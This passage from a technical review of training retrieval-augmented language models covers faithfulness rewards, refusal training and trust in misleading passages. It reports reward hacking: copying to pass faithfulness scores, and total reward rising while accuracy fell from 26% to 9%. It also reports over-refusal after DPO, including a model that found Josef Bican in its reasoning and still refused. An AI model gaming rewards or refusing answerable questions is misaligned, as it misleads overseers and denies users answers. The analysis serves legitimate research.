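| Full ASC | 2.9 | 3.0 | 22.2 | 13.3 |
| No copy test | 2.5 | 2.6 | 33.3 | 11.2 |
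| No vacuity test | 4.0 | 2.9 | 21.3 | 19.1 |
| Credit of 0 or 1 only | 3.5 | 3.0 | 20.9 | 12.8 |
| One advantage per answer | 4.0 | 3.3 | 25.1 | 18.3 |

Removing the copy test lowered the error rate slightly, but the model copied more than it had before training. Removing the vacuity test raised the error rate on the three sets where the untrained model wrote the most vacuous sentences, and lowered it slightly on the other two. On ExpertQA, one of the three, whose questions were written by specialists, the error rate doubled from 3.7% to 7.5%. Going back to one advantage per answer made the model write more, but less reliably. Most of these versions were trained only once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

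A model trained against a copy test could learn to change just enough words to pass it. This didn't happen much. The share of authored sentences just below the copying threshold fell from 11.3% to 9.2%, and close paraphrases became rarer in 17 of the 20 combinations. Longer training or a stronger model might still lead to this, because the test only matches words. The experiments used models of up to 9 billion parameters and two sets of training questions.

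ASC also never rewards a refusal, even when the passages lack the answer. Pham and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining the method with training on when to refuse.

### When readers want quotation

Some researchers consider copying useful. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, train models to copy more from the retrieved text so that they invent less. This is a sensible way to reduce errors if copied sentences contain far fewer of them than sentences the model writes itself. Software can also verify a quotation by searching for it in the source, without relying on a support checker that might be wrong. Someone asking what a contract says about cancellation probably wants the clause itself, and GopherCite attached verbatim quotations to its answers for much the same reason.

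The experiments on Qwen3.5-9B don't really test this view, because their prompt told the model to answer in its own words, so copying broke an instruction that the score didn't account for. If the prompt had asked for quotations, copying would have been partly right.

Answers seem to be less useful to readers when a system relies on copying. Pham and colleagues cite *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), which found that more precise citations came with more copying and lower perceived usefulness. Some questions also require connecting several passages. The bridge passages contain no sentence stating that the bridge replaced a ferry in May 1932, so a model that only quotes leaves the reader to infer this.

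GRPO taught the model to quote, but its answers contained about 40% fewer of ASQA's short answers after training. A useful quotation has to address the question as well as match the source, and the faithfulness score measures only the match. Pham and colleagues say that plain faithfulness rewards already meet the needs of applications that prefer quotation, which seems too generous. DPO came closer to a usable quoting model, since it copied more while losing only about 8% of the short answers. A system meant for quotation would need a reward for choosing the right passage, and quotation marks so that readers know whose words they are reading.

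### Rewarding correctness and citations together

Yuan and colleagues argue that adding a usefulness score to one that ignores usefulness can cause a new problem, which they call aggregation-induced reward hacking. Suppose one answer is correct but has no citation, and another has a perfect citation but doesn't answer the question. With equal weights, both earn 1 out of 2. GRPO uses only the total, so it reinforces them equally. If citing is easier to learn than answering, most of the early gains come from citations, and the model soon writes few correct answers that training could reinforce.

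Their clearest evidence comes from mathematics, where the model was rewarded for a correct answer, the right format and staying within a length limit. Over five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 out of 3 while accuracy fell from 26% to 9%. In one of their question-answering examples, a retrieved document names the correct answer, Rob Davies. The model cited the document and fluently described the Department of Trade and Industry, but never named him. Checking whether the document supports the model's statements would not catch this omission.

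Yuan and colleagues tried to fix this by changing the weights during training. Their method gives more weight to a reward that is lower than the others, varies a lot between answers, or has stopped improving. A low reward can shift the weights a lot. With the settings for ELI5, a correctness score of 0.15 and a citation score of 0.70 would give correctness a weight of 1.96 and citation a weight of 0.04, if the two rewards were equal in variation and recent improvement.

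The table gives correctness followed by citation quality, both out of 100.

| Model and questions | Untrained | Equal weights | Changing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ASQA | 45.8 / 54.7 | 60.0 / 90.3 | 66.1 / 93.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ELI5 | 21.7 / 38.9 | 14.8 / 71.7 | 65.3 / 77.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, ASQA | 52.1 / 57.9 | 58.8 / 82.8 | 63.9 / 89.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, ELI5 | 22.2 / 39.0 | 18.0 / 44.6 | 23.5 / 59.5 |

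Equal weights lowered correctness only on ELI5. On ASQA both measures rose, so adding rewards together doesn't always lead to hacking. On ELI5, the changing weights produced better citations and more correct answers than the equal weights did, so they also achieved a higher equal-weight total than training with equal weights had reached. This differs a little from the copying problem, where more training on the plain faithfulness score leads further from the goal. Here, raising the total would have roughly served the goal, but training stalled before it could.

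The rise in Llama's ELI5 correctness from 22 to 65 may overstate how much its answers improved. An entailment model computes this score by checking whether the answer implies a list of reference claims, and the same score was part of the training reward. Llama may therefore have learned to answer much better, or just to produce what the entailment model accepts. Each result also comes from a single run tested on about 200 questions. Yuan and colleagues note that their method balances rewards without checking whether they are valid. If a citation score favours copying, for example, changing its weight only changes how strongly training encourages copying.

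### When correctness and faithfulness rose together

More encouraging results come from CRAFT, the training method that Liu and colleagues developed in their work on whether faithfulness training hurts accuracy. It trains models to write a structured explanation before a short answer. The full format has a plan, a list of the documents to use, the reasoning and the answer. GRPO then adds four rewards with equal, fixed weights:

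- correct formatting
- citing the documents that the data set marks as relevant
- an exact match with a reference answer
- a model judge's average over four checks, such as whether the cited documents support the reasoning

The judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, also measured faithfulness in the final tests, but there it gave each explanation one overall verdict instead of averaging the four checks. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of questions that need facts from several documents.

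| Questions | Exact match (%): untrained | CRAFT without judge reward | Full CRAFT | Judged faithful (%): untrained | CRAFT without judge reward | Full CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 35.8 | 51.5 | 53.1 | 58.5 | 82.0 | 83.9 |
| HotpotQA | 56.5 | 62.5 | 64.1 | 83.3 | 94.8 | 96.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 57.9 | 76.5 | 78.2 | 76.9 | 94.7 | 96.8 |

Correctness and judged faithfulness improved together on all three datasets. The middle columns show that most of the gain in faithfulness appeared even when the judge supplied no reward, so it is unlikely to come mainly from the model learning what the judge scores highly, even though the same judge was used for training and testing. Two annotators also agreed with the judge on 93% of individual checks across 500 explanations from the trained model, although all the explanations came from MuSiQue.

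In the same columns, rewarding judged faithfulness directly added only about two points. The rest of the gain came from rewards that a program can calculate from reference answers and labelled documents. Ordinary user questions come with neither, so a team training on them would depend much more on the judge. On news questions from outside the training data, CRAFT raised judged faithfulness from 19% to 49%, so about half the explanations still failed.

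Smaller models trained with the same four rewards did much worse. Qwen2.5-0.5B, with the full format, averaged 0.88 out of 1 on the judge's four checks by the end of training, but the same judge's overall verdict passed fewer than 2% of its explanations on the test questions. With a simpler format that omitted the plan, 84% to 91% of its explanations passed, but none of its answers on the three sets was exactly correct.

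In the opposite case, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with the faithfulness reward but without the document list raised its exact-match score on MuSiQue from 17% to 32%, while its judged faithfulness fell from 39% to under 1%.

Liu and colleagues attribute the smallest model's results to its capacity, which fits Yuan and colleagues' finding about easy rewards. The 7-billion-parameter model could already answer a third to over half of the questions, so its samples often included correct answers for GRPO to reinforce. The smallest model almost never earned the answer reward, so training improved whatever else it could. Adding a correctness reward therefore seems to help only if the model can sometimes earn it.

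Zhou and colleagues report a similar result for a model that runs its own searches. Trained with extra rewards for faithful reasoning, it was more accurate than a comparable version of Search-R1 and used retrieved information properly about 14% more often. Like CRAFT, it answers questions that have short reference answers, which a vague sentence or an irrelevant quotation can't match. Long answers to open-ended questions can't be checked this simply, and a generator can also hack a checker that scores their correctness.

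## Refusing when the passages do not suffice

A refusal contains no claims for a support checker to test, so counting unsupported claims can't show whether the refusal was warranted. Training therefore needs a separate label for whether the passages contain an answer. Without one, refusals can become more common while the score rises, as happened in Pham and colleagues' run with a copy penalty.

With that label there are four cases.

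| | The model answers | The model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The passages contain an answer | Right choice, though the answer may still be wrong | Needless refusal |
| The passages contain no answer | Unwarranted answering | Warranted refusal |

An unwarranted answer may still be true if the model learned the fact in training. A model that only becomes more cautious gives fewer unwarranted answers but more needless refusals. To reduce both, it must get better at recognising when the passages suffice.

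### When a question counts as answerable

Song and colleagues call a question answerable if the passages support at least one claim in its reference answer. Their software searches the passages for the reference wording, then uses the entailment model TRUE to check whether any matching passage supports the claim. For the question "How many state parks are there in Virginia?", the reference answer is 38. One retrieved passage mentions 38 miles of the Appalachian Trail, so the word search finds a match, but TRUE rejects it.

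The second check leaves 610 of 948 ASQA questions answerable, compared with 779 under the word search alone. On QAMPARI, whose questions ask for lists of names, it leaves 295 of 1,000, compared with 586. So for about half the QAMPARI questions that pass the word search, whether a refusal counts as right depends on which check is used.

A question counts as answerable if the passages support just one claim from the reference answer, so the label doesn't separate partial answers from complete ones. If a user asks when a bridge opened and who designed it, and the passages give only the date, the best response gives the date and says that the passages don't name the designer, but the label only requires some kind of answer. A question may also be labelled unanswerable when a passage contains a good answer that the reference lacks. This is a particular concern for ELI5, where the reference is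 three claims taken from a longer reply and 793 of 1,000 test questions count as unanswerable.

### How Trust-Align builds its pairs

Trust-Align, Song and colleagues' training method, starts with about 10,000 questions from the training portions of ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5. The researchers favour questions that a language model rates as hard to answer without extra information. For each question they retrieve 100 documents and pick five that cover the reference answers as well as all 100 do. They then recombine documents so that the same question appears with support for more or less of its answer. The unanswerable versions use documents that resemble the useful ones but support no reference claim. This produces 69,503 pairings of a question with a set of documents.

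For an answerable set, GPT-4 joins the supported reference claims into a natural answer, and software adds the smallest group of citations that covers those claims. For an unanswerable set, the preferred answer is a fixed apology for not finding an answer.

The rejected answers are mistakes a model actually made. LLaMA-2-7B, fine-tuned on the same three sources, answers all 69,503 sets, and 40,985 of its answers contain at least one of five types of error.

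| Error | Answers | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Unwarranted answering | 13,067 | 0.50 |
| Needless refusal | 8,786 | 0.50 |
| Inaccurate or missing claims | 14,783 | 0.40 |
| Redundant citations | 12,656 | 0.34 |
| Citations that don't support the statement | 9,592 | 0.26 |

The last three errors often occur together, and 19,132 answers have at least one of them. The researchers score an answer's severity by multiplying the size of each error by its weight and adding the results. A refusal error always has size 1, while the sizes of the others vary. For example, an answer with a citation precision of 0.6 has a redundant citation error of size 0.4, which is multiplied by a weight of 0.34 to add about 0.14 to the score. The researchers then take the worst half of the answerable sets and the worst half of the unanswerable ones, which gives them about 19,000 pairs for DPO.

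The ranking does not distinguish between mistakes on unanswerable questions. Each is an unwarranted answer with a severity of 0.5, so a cautious guess ranks the same as a page of fabricated claims.

### Computing a Trust-Score

Trust-Score is the average of three scores:

Trust-Score = (refusal score + correctness score + citation score) / 3

The refusal and citation scores both use F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). The refusal score averages two F1 values, one for refusals and one for answers. For refusals, precision is the share of refusals that were warranted, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused. For answers, precision is the share of answered questions that were answerable, and recall is the share of answerable questions that the model answered. The citation score is the F1 of citation precision and recall on the questions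 the model answered.

For correctness, take each answerable question that the model answered and find the share of the available reference facts that its answer includes. Let S be the sum of these shares. Precision is S divided by the number of questions answered, recall is S divided by the number answerable, and their F1 simplifies to

correctness score = 2S / (questions answered + questions answerable)

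Suppose six of ten questions are answerable. A careful model answers five of these six and one of the four unanswerable questions. It refuses the other four questions, three of which are unanswerable, so its precision and recall for refusals are both 3/4 and the F1 is 0.75. The F1 for answers is 0.83, and the refusal score is 0.79. If its answers to the five answerable questions include 60% of the available facts on average, S is 3 and the correctness score is 6/12, or 0.50. With a citation score of 0.80, its Trust-Score is 0.70. The table compares it with two cruder models, assuming their answers are of the same quality.

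| Model | Refusal | Correctness | Citation | Trust-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Always answers | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Always refuses | 0.29 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

### Better scores, but sometimes fewer correct answers

Song and colleagues trained nine small open models from 2023 and 2024 and tested each on three sets of questions. Their models had a higher Trust-Score than every baseline in 26 of the 27 combinations of model and question set. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on ELI5, where their model scored 45.0 and FRONT scored 46.3. FRONT is an earlier method that trains a model to select quotations and then write an answer with citations.

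LLaMA-3-8B scored 69.2 on ASQA and 55.0 on QAMPARI when trained with Trust-Align, compared with 56.7 and 18.9 when trained with FRONT. Much of that lead comes from the Trust-Align model's ability to refuse, since the FRONT model answered at least 99% of the questions in every dataset. Prompting the untrained LLaMA-3-8B to refuse when the documents didn't help was not an adequate substitute for training, because the model then answered only 1.5% of ASQA questions, compared with about 90% without that instruction.

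Compared with the baselines, the correctness score rose for all nine models on QAMPARI, but for only five on ELI5 and two on ASQA. Song and colleagues give two reasons for the weaker results: models that rarely refuse get credit on more of the answerable questions, and answers from memory inflate the score.

The second reason fits the ordinary correctness measure, on which FRONT's LLaMA-2-7B led the Trust-Align version by 41 to 25 on ASQA. It fits their own measure less well, since that counts only facts found in the passages. Answering an unanswerable question from memory lowers the score because it adds nothing to S and one to the denominator. Memory can still help when the model recalls a fact that the passages also contain. FRONT still led on this measure, but by a smaller margin of 60 to 52.

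Their detailed ASQA results let us test the first reason. Dividing a model's correctness recall by the share of answerable questions it answered gives the share of available facts that those answers included.

| Model | Correctness score: FRONT | Trust-Align | Available facts included when answering (%): FRONT | Trust-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 60.5 | 52.5 | 77 | 69 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 63.2 | 59.8 | 79 | 74 |
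| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6 | 55.0 | 80 | 74 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 63.3 | 52.2 | 81 | 69 |

The Trust-Align models left out more facts even when they answered. If LLaMA-3.2-3B's answers had included 79% of the facts, it would have scored 64.0 and beaten FRONT despite refusing more, even though Song and colleagues use it to illustrate the effect of refusals. For Qwen2.5-7B, refusals account for about half the gap.

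Some of FRONT's extra facts may have come from memory, but the researchers didn't measure this. They did measure it for prompted models. On ASQA, 12.7% of GPT-4's claims matched the reference answer without appearing in the passages, compared with 8.7% for the trained LLaMA-3-8B. So models do rely on memory, but this hasn't been shown to explain the lost correctness. Trust-Align seems to have made models' answers somewhat less complete.

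### When DPO made models too cautious

DPO gave a higher Trust-Score than SFT on the preferred answers in 26 of 27 settings. Citations improved most consistently, in 25 settings. The refusal score fell in 10, usually by less than two points. The table shows four models on ASQA, where 64% of questions are answerable. Each cell gives the result after SFT, then after DPO.

| Model | Questions answered (%) | Refusal score | Correctness score | Trust-Score |
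|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 63.8 / 41.7 | 63.9 / 58.6 | 45.6 / 38.6 | 60.9 / 58.9 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 68.0 / 77.9 | 65.5 / 66.4 | 49.2 / 59.8 | 63.4 / 70.1 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 69.0 / 56.4 | 66.1 / 65.5 | 52.4 / 53.9 | 66.5 / 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.2 / 49.5 | 60.6 / 63.8 | 47.3 / 55.2 | 60.3 / 65.9 |

DPO lowered the Trust-Score in only one setting, LLaMA-3.2-1B. The model answered so few questions that it must have refused at least 35% of the answerable ones.

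A refusal score can also improve while the model makes one of the two errors much more often. DPO cut Qwen2.5-3B's unwarranted answers from 62% to 29% of unanswerable questions, but raised its needless refusals from 17% to 39% of answerable ones. That trade may suit a medical reference tool but not a general search assistant. Song and colleagues describe the fall in answering after preference training as favourable, which is reasonable only while a model still answers too often.

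Excessive refusal was worse in some later models. In *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-3.1-8B on the Trust-Align data. The model answered 72% of ASQA questions after SFT but only 34% after DPO. On ELI5 the rate fell from 21% to under 5%, so the model refused at least 78% of the answerable questions, and its refusal score dropped from 66 to 57. Gemma-2-9B also answered fewer ASQA questions after DPO, but its refusal score on that dataset rose from 67 to 70. The same preference pairs can evidently improve one model's refusals while making another model refuse too often.

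### Rewards for answering, citing and refusing

Sim and colleagues also trained models with GRPO, using a reward that treats the four cases differently. A plain correctness reward can't do this because, as Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Search-G1*, it gives equal credit to answers from memory and answers based on retrieved evidence. The table shows the reward for a one-sentence response, excluding the points for correct formatting.

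| Passages | Response | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Contain an answer | Correct, with a good citation | 1.5 |
| Contain an answer | Correct, with a bad citation | 0.5 |
| Contain an answer | Wrong | 0.5 |
| Contain an answer | Refusal | 0 |
| Contain no answer | Refusal | About 1 |
| Contain no answer | Any answer | 0 |

Suppose a model assigns probability p to the question being answerable. If it predicts that its answer will be correct and well cited, answering earns 1.5p on average and refusing earns 1 − p, so it should answer whenever p is above 0.4. If it predicts that the answer or the citation will be wrong, the threshold rises to 0.67. A wrong answer to an answerable question still earns more than a refusal.

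The bad-citation penalty therefore also affects refusals. Without it, a correct answer with a bad citation would earn 1, and the threshold would drop from 0.67 to 0.5. When the researchers removed the penalty, Qwen3-8B answered almost every question, and its refusal score on QAMPARI fell from 68 to 23, the score of a model that never refuses.

Training had two stages. The first used 300 answerable questions and rewarded only answers, citations and format. The second used 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable, and added the reward for refusing. The table below shows results for models that reason before answering. They were tested on ExpertQA, which was not in the training data and where 31% of questions are answerable. Each cell shows the percentage of questions answered, then the refusal score.

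| Model | Untrained | First stage only | Second stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 82 / 42 | 94 / 31 | 85 / 42 | 69 / 53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83 / 44 | 99 / 26 | 81 / 46 | 53 / 61 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 98 / 27 | 98 / 26 | 98 / 27 | 45 / 64 |

The first stage unsurprisingly encouraged answering, since it contained no unanswerable questions. Oddly, the second stage had little effect by itself but a large effect after the first. On the three main sets, the two stages together scored an average of 6.8 points higher on Trust-Score than the second stage alone. Sim and colleagues suggest that learning to answer, cite and refuse at once makes the reward too noisy.

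The method failed on some models that don't reason before answering. The standard versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B ended up answering every question in all three main sets. GRPO can reinforce a refusal only if the model samples one, so if the first stage eliminates refusals, the second may have none to reward.

The models' reasoning also showed that they sometimes find the answer and still refuse. Asked who has scored the most goals in world football, one model identified Josef Bican in its reasoning, citing two sources for his 805 goals, then apologised for finding nothing. Adding a reward for agreement between the reasoning and the final decision made them agree 8% more often on average, but lowered the Trust-Score by 1.2%.

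### How the share of refusals shifts a model

The balance of the pairs matters most for questions where the model can't tell whether the passages suffice. Suppose a share q of the pairs for such questions prefers refusing to answering. The DPO loss is lowest when the model predicts that preference with probability q, which requires

change in log-odds of refusing = log(q/(1 − q)) / β

If half of the preference pairs favour refusal, training does not change how often the model refuses. Among the refusal errors that Song and colleagues collected, before they selected the worst, 60% were unwarranted answers, for which the preferred response is a refusal. With their β of 0.5, the odds of refusing would increase 2.2-fold at that share, so a model that refused 30% of these questions before training would refuse 49% afterwards. With a β of 0.1, it would refuse 96%. Real models can partly tell which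 questions to refuse, and training rarely reaches the minimum of the loss, but a mild imbalance could explain some of the caution after DPO.

When Song and colleagues removed all unanswerable questions from the training data, LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3-8B answered every ASQA question. In a milder test, dropping only the pairs with refusal errors raised LLaMA-2-7B's answering rate from 65% to 79% and cut its refusal score by 2.8 points. But dropping only the pairs with citation errors raised the rate to 77% and cut the score by 2.2 points, so the loss of refusal pairs was probably not the main cause. In Sim and colleagues' experiments, increasing the mixed data in the second stage from 300 to 3,000 questions, with the proportions unchanged, lowered the answering rate on all three main sets.

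One way to balance the preference data is to use every question twice. *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization* (Maniyar, Singh and Reddy, 2026) does this with 1,918 Australian legal questions. The reference answer is preferred to a fixed refusal when the prompt contains the right source text, and the refusal is preferred when the text comes from an unrelated document. A model that favours refusing regardless of the source text therefore gets one of the two pairs wrong.

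They chose LLaMA-3.2-1B, which badly needed a better balance between refusing and answering. When told to refuse if the text was insufficient, it refused 87% of questions with the wrong text and 53% with the right text. Without that instruction, it almost always answered from the right text. The description of its responses to the wrong text is ambiguous, but it seems to have pointed out the missing information in its own words 79% of the time and made up or assumed an answer the rest of the time. If so, deleting one sentence from the prompt removed most of the needless refusals and made the model only slightly less likely to recognise insufficient text, and any training method should have to do better than that shorter prompt.

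A model trained on balanced pairs also learns only the distinction those pairs contain. It can easily reject a text from an unrelated case by its topic, but it has to read closely to notice that a detailed passage about the Ostrey Bridge omits the opening date. Trust-Align's unanswerable sets are closer to this harder case because their documents were chosen to resemble the useful ones.

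## When the retrieved passage is wrong

Researchers who build preference pairs disagree about what a model should do when a passage gives a clear but false answer. Suppose a prompt asks which country the footballer Bobby Moore was a citizen of, and the only passage calls him an American. The two candidate answers are "the United States" and "the United Kingdom".

| Training method | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
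|---|---|---|
| Context-DPO | The United States | The United Kingdom |
| SCOPE | The United Kingdom | The United States |

In Context-DPO, Bi and colleagues use the answer that follows the altered passage as the preferred answer. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCOPE, which uses the true answer as the preferred answer when a false hint has misled the model.

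The two data sets have the same prompt and answers but different labels, so combining them can't show which labels are right. As with refusals, an even mix of labels would leave the model's odds unchanged, and an uneven mix would push it towards the more common label, whether the passage came from an official register or a joke forum. Both sets of labels are reasonable, but they are based on different rules about when to trust a source, and the prompt includes neither rule.

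### When each rule makes sense

Following the passage works well for private and recently updated documents. If an employee asks how much leave the company allows, the answer is in the current handbook, and what the model remembers about typical leave policies is irrelevant. The same goes for contracts, price lists and news from after the model's training. Errors in such documents are also easy to trace and correct, whereas editing the source won't fix mistakes a model makes by answering from memory instead.

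This rule can produce more correct answers even when neither source is an authority. *RPO* (Yan and Ling, 2025) sorts the questions in PopQA, which covers well-known and obscure subjects, by whether Llama-2-7B could answer correctly on its own and whether the retrieval was correct. Retrieval was right and the model wrong on 42.3% of questions, while the reverse was true on 6.4%. Choosing perfectly between the two sources would therefore add at most 6.4 points over a model that always took the right answer from correct retrieval. Llama-2-7B is an old model with little knowledge by current standards, so a stronger model could probably gain more.

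The open web is a harder case. In May 2024 Google's search engine advised people to add glue to pizza sauce and to eat a rock a day. Pham and Tran (2026) point out in *Don't Pick a Winner* that both answers were faithful to retrieved pages, one a joke in a forum thread and the other a satirical article. They also cite a finding that 57% of web queries retrieve paragraphs that contradict each other. For a question like the one about pizza, most users would want the model to use what it learned in training.

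Researchers also disagree about which mistake models make by default. Bi and colleagues found that larger and more advanced models tended to follow altered passages less often. Llama-2-13B followed them on 55% of single-fact questions, less often than the smaller Llama-2-7B. But Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, found that models including GPT-4o relied too much on the passages they were given, whether or not these were accurate.

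The kind of false passage may explain much of the difference. Bi and colleagues swapped names, which can produce implausible claims, such as a Bosnian politician leading the United States. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite correct passages to support a wrong answer, and also collected mistaken posts from Reddit. Models probably accept coherent falsehoods more often than clumsy substitutions.

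### What pushing a model towards its passages costs

Models can also misread a passage when they are pushed to rely on it. *FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested methods that make models stick to passages, either through prompts or by changing decoding, which is how a model picks each word. The test questions came with passages that contradicted the model's memory, and the passage's answer counted as correct. The table gives each kind of error as a percentage, first on MuSiQue and then on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test.

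| Method | Answered from memory | Took the wrong answer from the passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 / 16.4 | 5.2 / 7.1 |
| Prompting | 9.0 / 9.0 | 6.4 / 14.1 |
| Decoding | 7.3 / 9.0 | 14.3 / 16.4 |

The total of the two kinds of error fell slightly with prompting and rose with decoding. These methods made models more obedient to the passage but worse at comprehending it, which offset most of the gain. None of this work involved preference training, so it is only a warning about what such training might do.

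In a later test of Context-DPO, *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports that the training raised Llama-3.1-8B's exact-match score on ConFiQA's single-fact questions from 49% to 77%, but left Qwen3-8B at 64%. Qwen3-8B's scores changed by no more than half a point on any test set. If the training had altered the model without making it follow passages more closely, some scores would probably have shifted more, so the training may have been too weak to affect it. Both tests count following a false passage as a success, so neither shows whether the trained models became worse at rejecting one.

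### One pair of answers in four contexts

Sun and colleagues wanted a model to resist false hints without losing the benefit of true ones. They built MIST, a benchmark of 1,000 questions, 800 adapted from existing tests and 200 written by annotators. Each question appears in four versions:

- with no added context
- with a misleading hint that points to a plausible wrong answer
- with a hint that points to the right answer
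- with related text that doesn't help

The hints include printed answer keys, lecture notes, search snippets and sentences from retrieved documents. In one example, a subscription costs $16 a month with no signup fee, and another costs $13 a month with a $30 signup fee. The task is to work out how much the cheaper one saves over 15 months. The correct answer is $15, but a "retrieved reference sentence" gives $45, which ignores the fee. Before training, Qwen3-4B calculated $45 and wrote that this agreed with the reference.

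The main measure is the share of right answers that a misleading hint turns wrong:

flip rate = (questions right without a hint and wrong with the misleading one) / (questions right without a hint)

Untrained Qwen3-4B answered 945 questions correctly without a hint, but got 331 of them (35.0%) wrong when given a misleading hint. Stronger models were misled less often. The rate was 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 10.5% for GPT-5.5, the lowest of the 23 models tested.

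To build SCOPE's training pairs, Sun and colleagues looked for the same kind of failure in a separate pool of 5,000 questions. The rejected answer is the model's own wrong response to the misleading version of the prompt. The preferred answer is usually its correct response to the version without a hint. If that response is missing or unusable, the model tries the misleading version again with the help of a private note, and software discards responses that mention the note. All four versions of the prompt are paired with the same two answers, and the model trains on the four pairs in equal proportions using ordinary DPO.

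The table compares this with other approaches. The SFT models were trained on SCOPE's prompts and preferred answers, but not its rejected answers. The first three columns of results give the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and method | No hint | Misleading hint | Correct hint | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 94.5 | 62.5 | 98.1 | 35.0 |
| Warning in the prompt | 92.8 | 80.2 | 96.5 | 18.3 |
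| SFT | 93.4 | 81.0 | 96.7 | 17.4 |
| DPO on misleading hints only | 91.7 | 80.5 | 95.4 | 19.1 |
| SCOPE | 95.0 | 80.7 | 98.1 | 16.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 69.5 | 54.4 | 78.5 | 31.5 |
| Warning in the prompt | 69.0 | 62.0 | 77.2 | 21.6 |
| SFT | 67.5 | 61.7 | 73.5 | 20.4 |
| DPO on misleading hints only | 70.9 | 63.3 | 56.4 | 23.3 |
| SCOPE | 72.0 | 63.1 | 80.0 | 20.6 |

SCOPE cut the flip rate by about half on Qwen and a third on Llama, with no loss on the other versions. Those versions matter because DPO on misleading hints alone lowered Llama's accuracy with a correct hint from 78.5% to 56.4%, well below the 70.9% that the same model scored with no hint. A model that ignored hints would have scored about 71% in both cases, so this one seems to have learned to avoid whatever answer a hint suggested, even when it could have found that answer by itself. Qwen lost less than 3 points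 in the same test, so the damage depends on the model.

Without any training, a fixed warning that outside context may be unreliable achieved about nine tenths of SCOPE's reduction in the flip rate under false hints on both models. SFT did about as well as SCOPE on this measure, and very slightly better on Llama. SCOPE's advantage is that it doesn't reduce accuracy elsewhere, which is clearest in the comparison with SFT on Llama. Each method had only one training run, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

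### Judging the source or defending a known answer

SCOPE's pairs don't require a model to judge any source, although Sun and colleagues call their goal selective trust. In the earlier pairs about the strike and the flood, the label changed with the passage, so a model had to use the passage to get both right. In SCOPE the label stays the same when the context changes, so a reward that depends only on the answer fits all four pairs.

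A model also can't use a hint's style, type of source or confidence to judge whether it is correct, because the annotators matched each correct hint to the misleading one in all three. Answer keys in MIST are therefore right as often as they are wrong, and so are forum posts. Before training, Qwen3-4B was misled far more easily by answer keys (a flip rate of 61%) than by forum posts (16%). Trusting answer keys more is sensible in ordinary life, where they are usually right, but it can't raise a model's score on the benchmark.

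The trained models still use context. A correct hint raised Qwen's accuracy by 3.6 points before training and 3.1 after, and Llama's by 9.0 before and 8.0 after. The harm from a misleading hint fell further, from 32 points to 14 on Qwen and from 15 to 9 on Llama. Most likely, the models learned to rely more on their own working and to use the hint when they are still unsure. This is useful, but it would not involve judging whether the source is reliable.

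This strategy also suits MIST's questions better than it suits retrieval. The subscription question contains every number needed to answer it, so the model can check the hint by doing the sum. It can't work out Bobby Moore's citizenship or a company's leave allowance from the question alone, so it has to either remember the answer or find it in the document. If the company's handbook changed last month, the model should use the handbook instead of the answer it remembers. Sun and colleagues describe the hints as cues inside a reasoning task rather than as competing sources of knowledge.

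SCOPE's results on other tests suggest similar limits. It improved accuracy on arithmetic problems with irrelevant details, from 81% to 91% for Llama. But learning to resist a false answer key evidently didn't teach the models to resist a user's false claims. On a test of whether models echo a user's mistaken belief, Qwen did so 18% of the time both before and after training, and Llama's rate barely changed.

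### Letting the correct source decide the label

Another way to choose a label is to check, for each question, whether the passage or the model's memory is right. Huang and colleagues do this in CR-DPO. The model first answers separately from memory and from the passage, then reasons about which answer to believe. If its memory is wrong, the researchers give it a correct passage and ask it to explain why the passage is right, which produces the preferred reasoning. They then tell it, falsely, that the passage is wrong and ask it to defend its own answer, which produces the rejected reasoning. If its memory is right, the reasoning that defends its own answer is preferred and the reasoning that defends the passage is rejected.

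Unlike SCOPE's pairs, these pairs sometimes reward the model for changing its answer. The researchers report an average improvement of 8.9% for Llama-3-8B, including on data sets not used in training. They score a model by averaging its accuracy with true passages and its accuracy with false ones. Accuracy with false passages can't exceed accuracy with no passage, because a false passage doesn't help the model answer anything new. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly without a passage can therefore score at most 80%.

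The model writes its reasons after being told which source to support, as with the hinted explanations in *ROSERAG*, so the label confirms only the conclusion, not the reasons. Training may still teach the model useful habits, such as comparing the passage with related facts.

Yan and Ling also let correctness decide, and they change the DPO loss as well. Their method, retrieval preference optimisation or RPO, has the model answer each question with and without retrieved passages, and keeps only the questions on which exactly one answer is right. They make three objections to using ordinary DPO on such pairs:

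1. The penalty for leaving the reference model protects the habit that training is supposed to change, since the reference model already trusts passages too much.
2. If the two answers keep their original prompts, one with passages and one without, the Z terms no longer cancel.
3. If both answers instead follow the prompt with passages, the answer from memory may start out so improbable that training can't make it win.

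The second objection is correct, and it is why most methods use a shared prompt. The third is less convincing because its proof assumes that training can change an answer's log-probability only slightly. DPO sets no such limit, and a small β requires large changes.
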